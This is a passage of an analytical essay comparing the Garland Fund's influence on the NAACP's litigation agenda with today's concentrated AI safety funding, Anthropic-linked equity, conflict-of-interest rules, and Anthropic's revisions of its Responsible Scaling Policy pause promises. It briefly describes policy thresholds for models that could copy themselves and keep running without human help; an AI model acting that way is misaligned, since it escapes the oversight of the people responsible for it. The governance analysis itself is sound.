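The legal historian John Fabian Witt tells the story differently in his 2021 lecture *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022). The Fund's board of about a dozen included socialists, communists, trade unionists and liberal editors, and many of them distrusted the courts. Baldwin, its dominant figure, thought that class rather than race was the root of oppression. Witt adds in a later essay, *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), that Baldwin sided with the Communists against the NAACP grant, preferring to fund groups that campaigned for Black self-determination in the South. With the board this divided, one changed vote would have defeated the plan, and it is difficult to say what "the Fund" wanted.

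Witt also finds that the schools campaign had support inside the NAACP. W.E.B. Du Bois, the editor of its magazine and its most radical leader, applied to the Fund in 1924 for money to study school inequality in the South. Johnson argued the same year that better schools would help Black workers take their place in the industrial world. By 1929 most of the strikes the Fund had supported had failed, partly because employers could exploit racial divisions among workers. Ernst and Johnson told the board that until the country dealt with race, more money for unions would be "like pouring money down a sink".

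Francis partly agrees about this motive. In a shorter version of her argument, Francis (2015) wrote that an educated Black workforce served the Fund's interests in both labour and education. But she doubts that Du Bois was the source of the campaign, because he championed many causes, his influence in the NAACP was fading, and the final grant left out his magazine.

The NAACP received barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000 because the Wall Street crash had ruined the Fund's investments. Witt puts the litigation campaign at 3% of the Fund's total spending, though $30,000 out of nearly $2 million is closer to 1.5%. Neither figure measures the Fund's leverage well, because leverage depends on how much the money mattered to the recipient. The promised sum was more than ninety times the NAACP's 1924 legal defence fund, and White had rewritten the plan before anyone knew that most of the money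 would never come.

Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund by steering its money towards the NAACP's own agenda. By 2025 he found the question of co-optation less interesting, and he now describes a "mutual remaking" in which labour and Black organizations learned from one another. This is probably true of the Fund's whole circle, but it is too general to explain why one campaign replaced another.

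### What survives of the capture argument

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. The first, made between October 1929 and May 1930, removed the campaign against lynching from the plan. The second narrowed the plan from four areas to schools alone over the next four years.

Francis's argument is weaker for the second decision. Johnson's outline of June 1930 already put unequal school funding first. When the Fund's money ran short, its committee kept schools and transport, and the board approved only $10,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own full-time lawyer from 1934, then made the final cut, keeping only the schools because he decided that $10,000 could not pay for two national campaigns. The NAACP did not welcome the narrowing, and White had protested in 1933 about the abandoned issues, but lack of money forced it.

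The decision to attack segregation itself, not just unequal spending, also came from a lawyer's judgement. Nathan Margold, whom the NAACP hired with the grant, expected that it would have to sue for equal funding district by district and then enforce the rulings against officials who would keep evading them. If white and Black children attended the same schools, officials would find it harder to spend less on the Black children.

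Most of Francis's argument about the first decision holds up. Johnson had ranked lynching first in 1924, and White still put racial violence first in 1930. The Fund had changed its rules so that its own directors designed the projects, and lynching then disappeared from a plan that White had drafted to suit a director. Support within the NAACP for better schools doesn't explain the omission. White's list also suggests that lynching hadn't come to seem less urgent by 1930, though that innocent explanation remains possible, because NAACP leaders believed that their newspaper advertisements had sharply reduced lynchings in the mid-1920s.

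Witt's evidence weakens the idea that a united funder imposed an outside cause. Johnson helped write the plan, and nobody knows how far he was pressing his own views and how far he was anticipating those of his colleagues. Here it is almost impossible to separate the funder's instructions from the grantee's own adjustments.

The campaign's later history is ambiguous too. NAACP lawyers pursued it for about a quarter of a century, mostly with money from other sources, until the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. People who had worked on schools only to please the Garland Fund would have had little reason to continue after it closed. But the grant had paid for a legal strategy and helped to build a legal department, and an organization that has these tends to use them. The long campaign is therefore good evidence that the NAACP came to believe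 in the cause, but only weak evidence of what it would have chosen in 1929 with no conditions attached.

Whether this was mission drift depends on how one defines the mission. The NAACP sought equal rights before and after the grant, and Francis concedes that it kept pressing Congress for a law against lynching, though less than before. But its leaders had seen safety from violence as the condition for every other right. In 1916 its secretary, Roy Nash, said that all a Black American wanted was "a chance to live without a rope around his neck". If the mission was to secure that safety, the organization moved away from it, in large part because it needed money.

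### Rules that steer the funders

Funders also work within rules that favour some groups over others. In HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2025), the legal scholar David Pozen argues that the Garland Fund, which gave more than half of its nearly $2 million to the labour movement, would be hard to copy today. Since 1969, American private foundations have had to distribute a set share of their assets each year, now 5%, or pay a penalty. Pozen explains that grants to public charities count towards this share automatically, which discourages a focus on labour unions. A foundation that simply follows its accountants' advice could therefore steer a movement away from strikes.

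Pozen also thinks tax law pushes foundations toward litigation. Witt doubts this, for a reason that applies to restricted grants generally. If a movement needs lawsuits and organizing in fixed proportions, cheaper lawsuits free up money for organizing, and the movement does more of both. A subsidy for lawsuits pulls a movement away from organizing only when one can replace the other. Witt allows that tax incentives can help one faction when a movement is already divided over tactics. Something like this, he suggests, may have played a small part in the American left's turn from violence to nonviolence between the world wars, alongside the imprisonment of radical leaders and honest second thoughts about what worked.

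### When patronage changed agendas

In Francis's theory, the clearest condition for funder influence is a large offer to a group that cannot get the money elsewhere. Membership dues kept the NAACP running but could not finance a national legal campaign. Its independence therefore depended on what it wanted to do next as well as on whether it could cover its basic expenses.

It also mattered who designed the work. When the Garland Fund chose among applications, it paid the NAACP to fight lynching. After the Fund's directors began to choose their own projects, it paid the NAACP to do different work. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history offers, although the Fund's failures in the labour movement had also changed its directors' minds in the meantime.

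The new priority was already on the NAACP's list. A funder who moves the fifth item to the top meets less resistance than one who introduces a cause nobody in the group cares about, and the change is harder to recognize afterwards because the group can truthfully say it always cared about the issue. Chavez made a more drastic change by giving up economic pressure, which was central to organizing farm workers.

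Funding seems to have changed a movement's agenda less when the movement had already built its own strength. The civil rights groups of the 1960s attracted funders through protest, and the Black power agenda survived the grants. The NAACP of the 1920s also had an impressive record, including a Supreme Court victory, but the Fund treated that record as proof that the NAACP could run a campaign, not as a reason to let it decide which campaign to run.

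These conditions come from a handful of American cases, and scholars have more reason to write about a grant that redirected a movement than about one that changed nothing. So the conditions are more useful for identifying groups at risk than for predicting how often a funder will change a group's agenda.

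## Who pays for AI safety work and what the money favours

When Walter White rewrote the NAACP's plan to suit the Garland Fund, he had no other patron who could pay for a national campaign. Many AI safety groups have little more choice, because one grantmaker supplies about a third of the field's money. Unlike the NAACP, they also have the problem that some of the wealth behind their grants consists of shares in the companies they study. Most of the new money they expect from 2027 will come from such shares.

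### Today's funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter, puts Coefficient's grants for AI safety research since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. The newsletter later mistakenly gives this figure as Coefficient's total for every cause, which is far higher. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*) and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 alone (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Most of the $8 billion went to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

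The money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they helped create the separate organization that became Coefficient instead of hiring their own foundation staff. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, but the couple still have a say in which subjects are funded. For example, Good Ventures for a time would not fund work on the moral status of AI systems, but later became open to it again.

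Redwood Research depends on a few large grants. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it kept spending $2.9 million a year. Its tax filing does not list the donors who had stopped giving, so the drop may only reflect the end of a grant cycle. In November 2025, Coefficient granted it $36 million, which would last about twelve years at the 2024 rate of spending. Unless Redwood grows to match the grant, the money could make it quite independent until it needs to apply for more.

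Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other long-standing patron. He backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019, and he makes other grants that the fund does not list. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. He has defended a policy of, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic's founders would have found the money anyway, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly. He concedes that investing may signal approval and that he cannot give away shares he is unable to sell.

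Many of the other funding sources are connected to the same few people. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has directed $198 million towards reducing AI risk, largely to organizations that Coefficient and Tallinn also support. Even the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme is a partnership with Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called.

### The donations expected after the share offerings

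The money expected from the labs' shares would far exceed all of this. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. This pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If the newsletter's figures are roughly right, one per cent of the pledge would at least match what all funders together have spent on AI safety research since 2017.

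In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder held 1.8% of Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. By November, Anthropic's value had almost quadrupled, but the pledge's value had only tripled. The November figures imply that each founder held about 1.3%, so either Forbes's estimate was too high or new shares had diluted the founders' stakes.

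Anthropic's 5,300 employees may add a great deal to AI safety funding, and the company matches their gifts of equity with shares of its own. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg identified a large non-cash expense that Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors as a sign of the coming donations and their cost to shareholders. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also works with providers of donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and later make grants on their advice. These providers generally publish the grants without naming the donors who recommended them, so outsiders will have trouble tracing Anthropic money to the groups that receive it.

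The forecast of some $40 billion a year for American philanthropy is based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the two offerings would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and the forecast assumes that donors will spend a tenth of this each year. That is twice the legal minimum for private foundations, and rich founders have often given much more slowly. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction" early on, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

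Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and allows its board to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the offering price, 5% was worth about $75 billion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or respond to AI's effects on workers. Anthropic counts safety research among the work it does inside the company, so the fund may pay for little independent safety work.

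Smith names the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and Coefficient as the two main vehicles for the new wealth. The foundation plans to spend heavily on "AI resilience", roughly society's ability to withstand harm from AI, and has hired one of Coefficient's staff to lead its work on disease. Its wealth depends on OpenAI's shares rather than Anthropic's, so a group that offends donors tied to one lab might get funding from donors tied to the other. But neither set of donors would profit from a law that stopped both labs, so the foundation's arrival is less help to groups that want a pause.

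### How much of the wealth is Anthropic stock

All of the money in Anthropic's own fund comes from Anthropic, and the same is true by definition of the founders' pledge. The public record does not show how much of Good Ventures' money does. The tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* show total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024. Early in 2025, after that filing, Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. The stake was worth billions of dollars when Anthropic later went public. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report in which the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

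Bass (2026) claims in a post on X that the nonprofit is Good Ventures, that its Anthropic stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion by September 2026, and that the stake makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The filings neither confirm nor refute these claims. If the first two were right and the foundation's other assets had stayed at their 2024 level, Anthropic would have made up about half of its wealth, not clearly most of it.

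The transfer means the couple will not profit personally from selling the shares, but the conflict of interest remains because whichever nonprofit holds them can give more if Anthropic prospers. Tallinn's position is similar, and the proportion of his wealth in Anthropic is also unknown.

A group can therefore depend on Anthropic's share price without taking a dollar from Anthropic. Suppose a fund holds half its wealth in one company and supplies 60% of a group's budget, and its grants rise and fall with its wealth. If the share price halves, the fund loses a quarter of its wealth and cuts its grants by a quarter. The group loses 15% of its budget:

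60% of budget × 50% of wealth × 50% fall in price = 15%

This exposure grows as the share price rises. If the price quadruples, roughly as Anthropic's valuation did between February and November 2026, and the fund sells nothing, the shares will make up 80% of the fund. A halving of the price would then cost the group 24% of its budget, if the fund still supplies 60% of it.

But a small nonprofit can hardly cause a crash. In the original example, a critical report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the group 0.3% of its budget, or $15,000 out of $5 million. If the same report annoyed the fund's managers into ending the grant, the group would lose $3 million. A group therefore has a strong reason to soften its criticism of the company to keep the managers' support, but almost none to protect the share price. The exception is a group that campaigns to halt the training of more powerful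 models, since its success might well cause a crash and reduce its own income.

### Does the money soften criticism?

Many critics expect donors from Anthropic to favour groups that do not challenge Anthropic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted in Transformer, predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Donations could favour these groups even without such hesitation. Employees who share a workplace, friends and a view of the problem could each choose groups that made sense to them, and groups that test models or study how to control them would then get more than groups that want Anthropic to stop.

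Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of motive, because Coefficient refuses other kinds of work too. It turned down a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a platform for technical safety work, whose founder complained that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Tax law is another possible reason. American private foundations face a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying, so Good Ventures can fund research much more easily than a campaign to pass a bill.

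The timing also counts against Elmore's explanation. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 supported research years before Anthropic existed, so a stake in Anthropic cannot have caused its preference for research. The stake could still make that preference harder to give up now that public campaigns have become more promising.

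Some of the money has reached critics of Anthropic. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices and has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first, and one of its researchers sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the rating method. The falling scores would be hard to explain if Tallinn were protecting Anthropic from bad news. The method could still happen to reward what Anthropic does well, and only a scorer with no ties to any lab could check that.

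Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient. Moskovitz told The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A funder trying to silence criticism would be unlikely to do either.

However, none of these recipients campaigns for a halt. MIRI now does, but it received its large grants from Open Philanthropy before it began campaigning. The record so far fits a long-standing preference for research over protest better than it fits punishment for criticizing Anthropic, though either may leave a group like PauseAI US without a grant.

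### Does it pay for exaggerated alarm?

Bass makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic's success finances an organized effort to spread fear of AI. In his account, Good Ventures becomes richer as Anthropic does, and it funds both journalism about AI catastrophe and evaluators, such as METR, that would gain work and influence from rules adopted in response to that fear. Such rules would help Anthropic if smaller competitors found them harder to meet.

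Both accusations could be true at once. Donors might like work that presents AI as extremely dangerous but treats Anthropic gently, as the careful exception. To detect this, one would have to compare what the same group publishes about Anthropic and about its rivals after similar incidents.

Bass is right that the same funders support safety research and journalism. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from Longview, and Transformer depends mainly on Coefficient for funding. But he is plainly wrong that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, although some of its other funding could still come indirectly from Anthropic shares.

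Anthropic's wealth can only have amplified warnings about AI that already existed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making them long before anyone could buy Anthropic shares, and Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before OpenAI opened. Events such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 have also amplified the warnings.

A list of grants could show whether funders also pay for research that might find AI less dangerous than they thought, and whether researchers who find this keep their funding. It could not show whether the alarm about AI is exaggerated, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

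### Money for election campaigns

Campaign donations are more directly relevant to the charge about favourable rules, because much of this money comes from Anthropic and its staff. By March 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Its employees had given another $401,250 to campaigns supporting four such candidates, including the New York assembly member Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's donation to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

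Anthropic's $20 million was about a fifth of what the rival committee, Leading the Future, had at its start. It was still very large for AI safety advocacy, and more than half the size of the Redwood grant. The donations suggest that lab money does enter politics, where it goes to candidates who would regulate the industry. Protest groups that would shut down part of the industry remain short of funds.

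Either sincere concern or self-interest could explain these donations. Regulation would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but a company that already tests its models and publishes safety policies would have less to change. Anthropic's positions on particular clauses would be better evidence of its motives than its choice of candidates. If it supported a limit that would burden it more than its rivals, self-interest would be a poor explanation.

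Some donors have given more than calculation would recommend. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 to Bores, Wiener and similar causes in 2025, which was more than his income for that year.

Anthropic has promised that none of the equity in its new public benefit fund will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise does not cover the company's other money or its founders' personal donations, which have been the sources of political money so far.

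### Rules on conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* sets fairly strict rules for staff. Anyone who investigates or recommends grants must keep a list of relevant financial interests and relationships, including relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and update it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend that the person disclose the conflict to those who approve the grant, that an independent reviewer assess it, or that the person withdraw from the decision. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

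*Who Funds the Watchdogs* overlooks Coefficient's rules when it says that nothing prevents Holden Karnofsky from influencing grants. The rules require any employee who handles AI grants and is a close friend of his to disclose the friendship wherever it overlaps with their work. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that he had directly influenced any grant since then.

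A larger gap in the public summary is that it covers team members but not the Anthropic shares that the main donors have held or given away. Even if it covered those shares, the usual remedies would not help much. An employee with a conflict can hand a grant to a colleague, but all of Coefficient's staff depend on the same couple for most of the money they distribute.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards required at each level of model capability, leaves a similar gap. According to Transformer, the February 2026 version requires outside reviewers of Anthropic's safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A reviewer that depends on donated Anthropic shares could sell them as soon as it receives them and truthfully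 report that it owns no stake.

Potential recipients differ widely on whether they accept money from AI labs and their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Tarbell Center refuses it and currently doesn't accept personal donations from lab employees. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on such donations. The lack of a policy matters most for the Center for AI Safety, which got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 and might welcome new donors for that reason alone.

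Coefficient acknowledges part of the problem. Its October 2025 post, *AI safety and security need more funders*, conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked others to correct its blind spots. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he does not expect Coefficient to dominate the coming wave of giving.

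Coefficient has also told Transformer that it increasingly works with donors other than Good Ventures, but the $300 million it cited as an example was for global health and so did not diversify AI safety funding. New donors will diversify that funding only if they choose grants themselves. Coefficient invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and an Anthropic employee who accepts will be paying for grants that Coefficient's staff select.

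### Predictions and the first data

In March 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum turned these worries into predictions for the following five years. Its author expected that, if the worry was justified:

- money from Anthropic equity would grow to more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits
- groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than the field's funding as a whole
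- METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial government or other non-industry money

The author would admit being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half of the funding and groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The essay offered no baseline, and the nearest substitute is Coefficient's share of tracked research funding, which is 30 to 40%. Even if all of that money came from Anthropic shares, it would not exceed the threshold without money from Tallinn or others, and much of it comes from Facebook shares instead. Any count would also need a rule for grants from a fund that holds both Anthropic and Facebook shares.

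The size of the founders' pledge alone could make the first prediction come true soon after employees are free to sell their shares. The field would then depend more on Anthropic, but that would not be evidence that any group had changed its work or that any critic had lost funding.

The prediction about binding limits is a better test of favouritism, though nobody has yet published the growth figures needed to check it. The available evidence is mixed. Gates reported that grassroots groups are short of money, but committees that want AI safety laws grew fast in 2026, partly with Anthropic's help. The result may depend on whether binding limits include laws that require testing or only laws that can stop a company from training a model. Percentage growth would also exaggerate small groups' gains. A protest group that goes from $200,000 to $1 million grows much faster than an institute that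 goes from $20 million to $40 million, even though the dollar gap between them widens.

METR's budget is also a poor indicator. METR is short of researchers rather than money, so slow budget growth might only reflect that shortage.

A fairer test would follow individual groups after spring 2027. If groups that called for limits on Anthropic then lost donors, while similar groups that called for the same limits on OpenAI kept theirs, favouritism would be the most likely explanation.

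## Safety promises inside companies that compete

Frontier labs need investors and customers, though they can do without grants. Training the most capable models takes chips and electricity that only very large investors can pay for. Those investors expect revenue, and the customers who provide it can quickly switch to a better model. A lab that wants to do safety research on frontier models therefore has to keep releasing them about as fast as its rivals.

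In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document American companies publish before first selling shares to the public. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and had $131 billion on hand. The share offering a month later raised another $81 billion. These sums would cover about a quarter of the commitments, and the rest must come from future customers and investors. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Nolan reported that the protesters outside its headquarters in November wanted a ban on using AI in this way.

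### Why labs grow alike

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, identifies three pressures that make organizations in the same field resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from anyone else an organization depends on. California's SB 53, for example, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy a respected competitor when nobody is sure what works. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's soon after it published its own. Normative pressure comes from professionals who carry the same ideas of good practice from one organization to the next. The evaluators now called METR advised Anthropic on its policy and also promoted similar policies more widely.

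In DiMaggio and Powell's theory, organizations can become more alike without getting better at their work. Labs can settle on weak safeguards as easily as on strong ones, and a lab that others imitate can lead them to adopt either.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Level 3 required stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic later changed the policy's main clauses about pausing.

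| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2 (October 2024) | Version 3 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Try interim measures first, pause if they fall short | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Paying for a pause | Manage finances to support one | No such clause | No such clause |
| Rivals without safeguards | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower its own | Costliest safeguards become recommendations to the industry |

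In version 1 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) stated that it could not justify dangerous models by pointing to other companies' dangerous models. It allowed for loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but even then it would consult governments first. The company also advertised the promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, it called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A commenter on LessWrong recalls that almost every Anthropic employee they discussed the RSP with described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

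Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would have to admit how high the total risk was and press the US government to act. Version 2 also dropped the promise to keep enough money for a pause, and the changelog's list of the most notable changes omits this change.

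Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the security standard for level 3, which no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released the first model under that standard. Anthropic explains in the changelog that few employees could carry out such a theft, so they hardly affect the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks Anthropic did not have enough time to build protection against such insiders. Both reasons may be true, but only the first would still justify the weaker standard if Anthropic had had enough time.

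### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing level 3 safeguards, but protection against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation to the industry. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, such as keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems. The company grades its own progress towards these goals and may change them.

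Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. It also raised the threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the company no longer promises to make such a case.

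In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether a model's biological risks were low or high, and even a large laboratory trial had not settled the question. Second, the US federal government had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest security standards alone, and the think tank RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the policy's higher levels easy to comply with, but thought this would betray the policy's spirit.

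Karnofsky gives more weight to how the old policy affected staff. The company's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required protections by then without a pause, possibly one of several years. He felt this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models were still below the thresholds, though he doesn't think they made unreasonable calls. A safety rule can bias the measurements it relies on when an honest result could force such a long pause.

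### Learning or drift?

Anthropic clearly meets two parts of the test for mission drift, because it said it would pause and then withdrew the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company abandoned a commitment. Karnofsky replies that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy and that he never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal. METR's original proposal allowed escape clauses, but Anthropic's first version had only a narrow one for emergencies, and Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic at the time.

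The cause is harder to establish. Changes in the world explain little of it, because Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while reckless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky adds that the lack of regulation was not new by 2026.

What Anthropic had learned explains more of the change. It had found that its tests were ambiguous and that the higher safeguards were out of reach. But a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could stop. To conclude that it should continue, it must also believe that falling behind its competitors would be worse. Anthropic knew about competitors in 2023 and still promised to pause, but by 2026 a pause looked much more likely and would have harmed the company much more.

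Anthropic's defenders can answer that a lab which falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, so staying competitive serves the mission. German Social Democratic Party officials could have defended their caution in a similar way, by arguing that a banned party cannot make a revolution. The argument may be correct, but it makes drift almost impossible to detect, because any commercial decision can then be justified on safety grounds.

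Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's safety goals, and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have slowed Anthropic down and let a rival overtake it, so competition does not explain why the company left them out. Karnofsky's general distrust of rigid commitments might explain the omission. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and fears that staff will satisfy the letter of a bad rule at the expense of more useful work.

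Karnofsky is hardly neutral, since he disclosed in *We're Not Ready*, his 2023 post about pausing, that he had a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. Williams and Freund, who sell no AI models, reacted rather negatively at first but came to agree with most of the company's reasoning. Their agreement is some evidence that the argument persuades people who do not need Anthropic's revenue, although their institute belongs to the same movement.

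Anthropic probably drifted from its promise to pause, because its reasoning depended on competition, which it had earlier refused to accept as an excuse. Nobody knows what a pause would have achieved, so it is unclear whether the company also drifted from its broader aim of reducing catastrophic risk.

### The share offering and the dates

Many critics connect version 3 of the policy with Anthropic's plans to sell shares. It took effect on February 24, 2026, twelve days after investors had valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft S-1 on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The offering was the largest in history by initial proceeds. The shares closed the next day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares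 close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By November 28 the company's market value had fallen from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion.

The planned offering could plausibly have influenced the policy. Investors might have worried about a promise to stop training, and lawyers tend to dislike firm public promises before a share sale because shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

The timing of Anthropic's policy revisions is weak evidence that money shaped them. The company announced funding rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, so any revision between the first and the last would have fallen within about three months of one. The strict first version appeared six days before Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in the company. If closeness to a deal proved that money had shaped a policy, it would also prove that money had produced that version's promise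 to pause.

The order of events also suggests that the public offering was not the main cause. Karnofsky began to push for the rewrite in February 2025, sixteen months before the draft filing. Anthropic had already accepted in October 2024, when investors valued it at about $18 billion, that its rivals' conduct could justify weaker safeguards. A general need for capital fits this history better than a plan to go public, but that explanation is harder to test because the company needed capital throughout the period. Successive drafts of version 3 would be better evidence than the dates, especially if the language about pausing changed after bankers or securities lawyers read it.

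Going public could still make a future pause harder. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned investors its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But in Mowshowitz's reading, the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The founders hold special voting rights, so outside shareholders cannot simply order them to go faster. A falling share price can still put pressure on them, because employees own shares and the company may need to sell more shares to pay for its computing.

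### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI made a promise that was easier to measure in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people within four years.

Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research but left for Anthropic in August. Leike, who also went to Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

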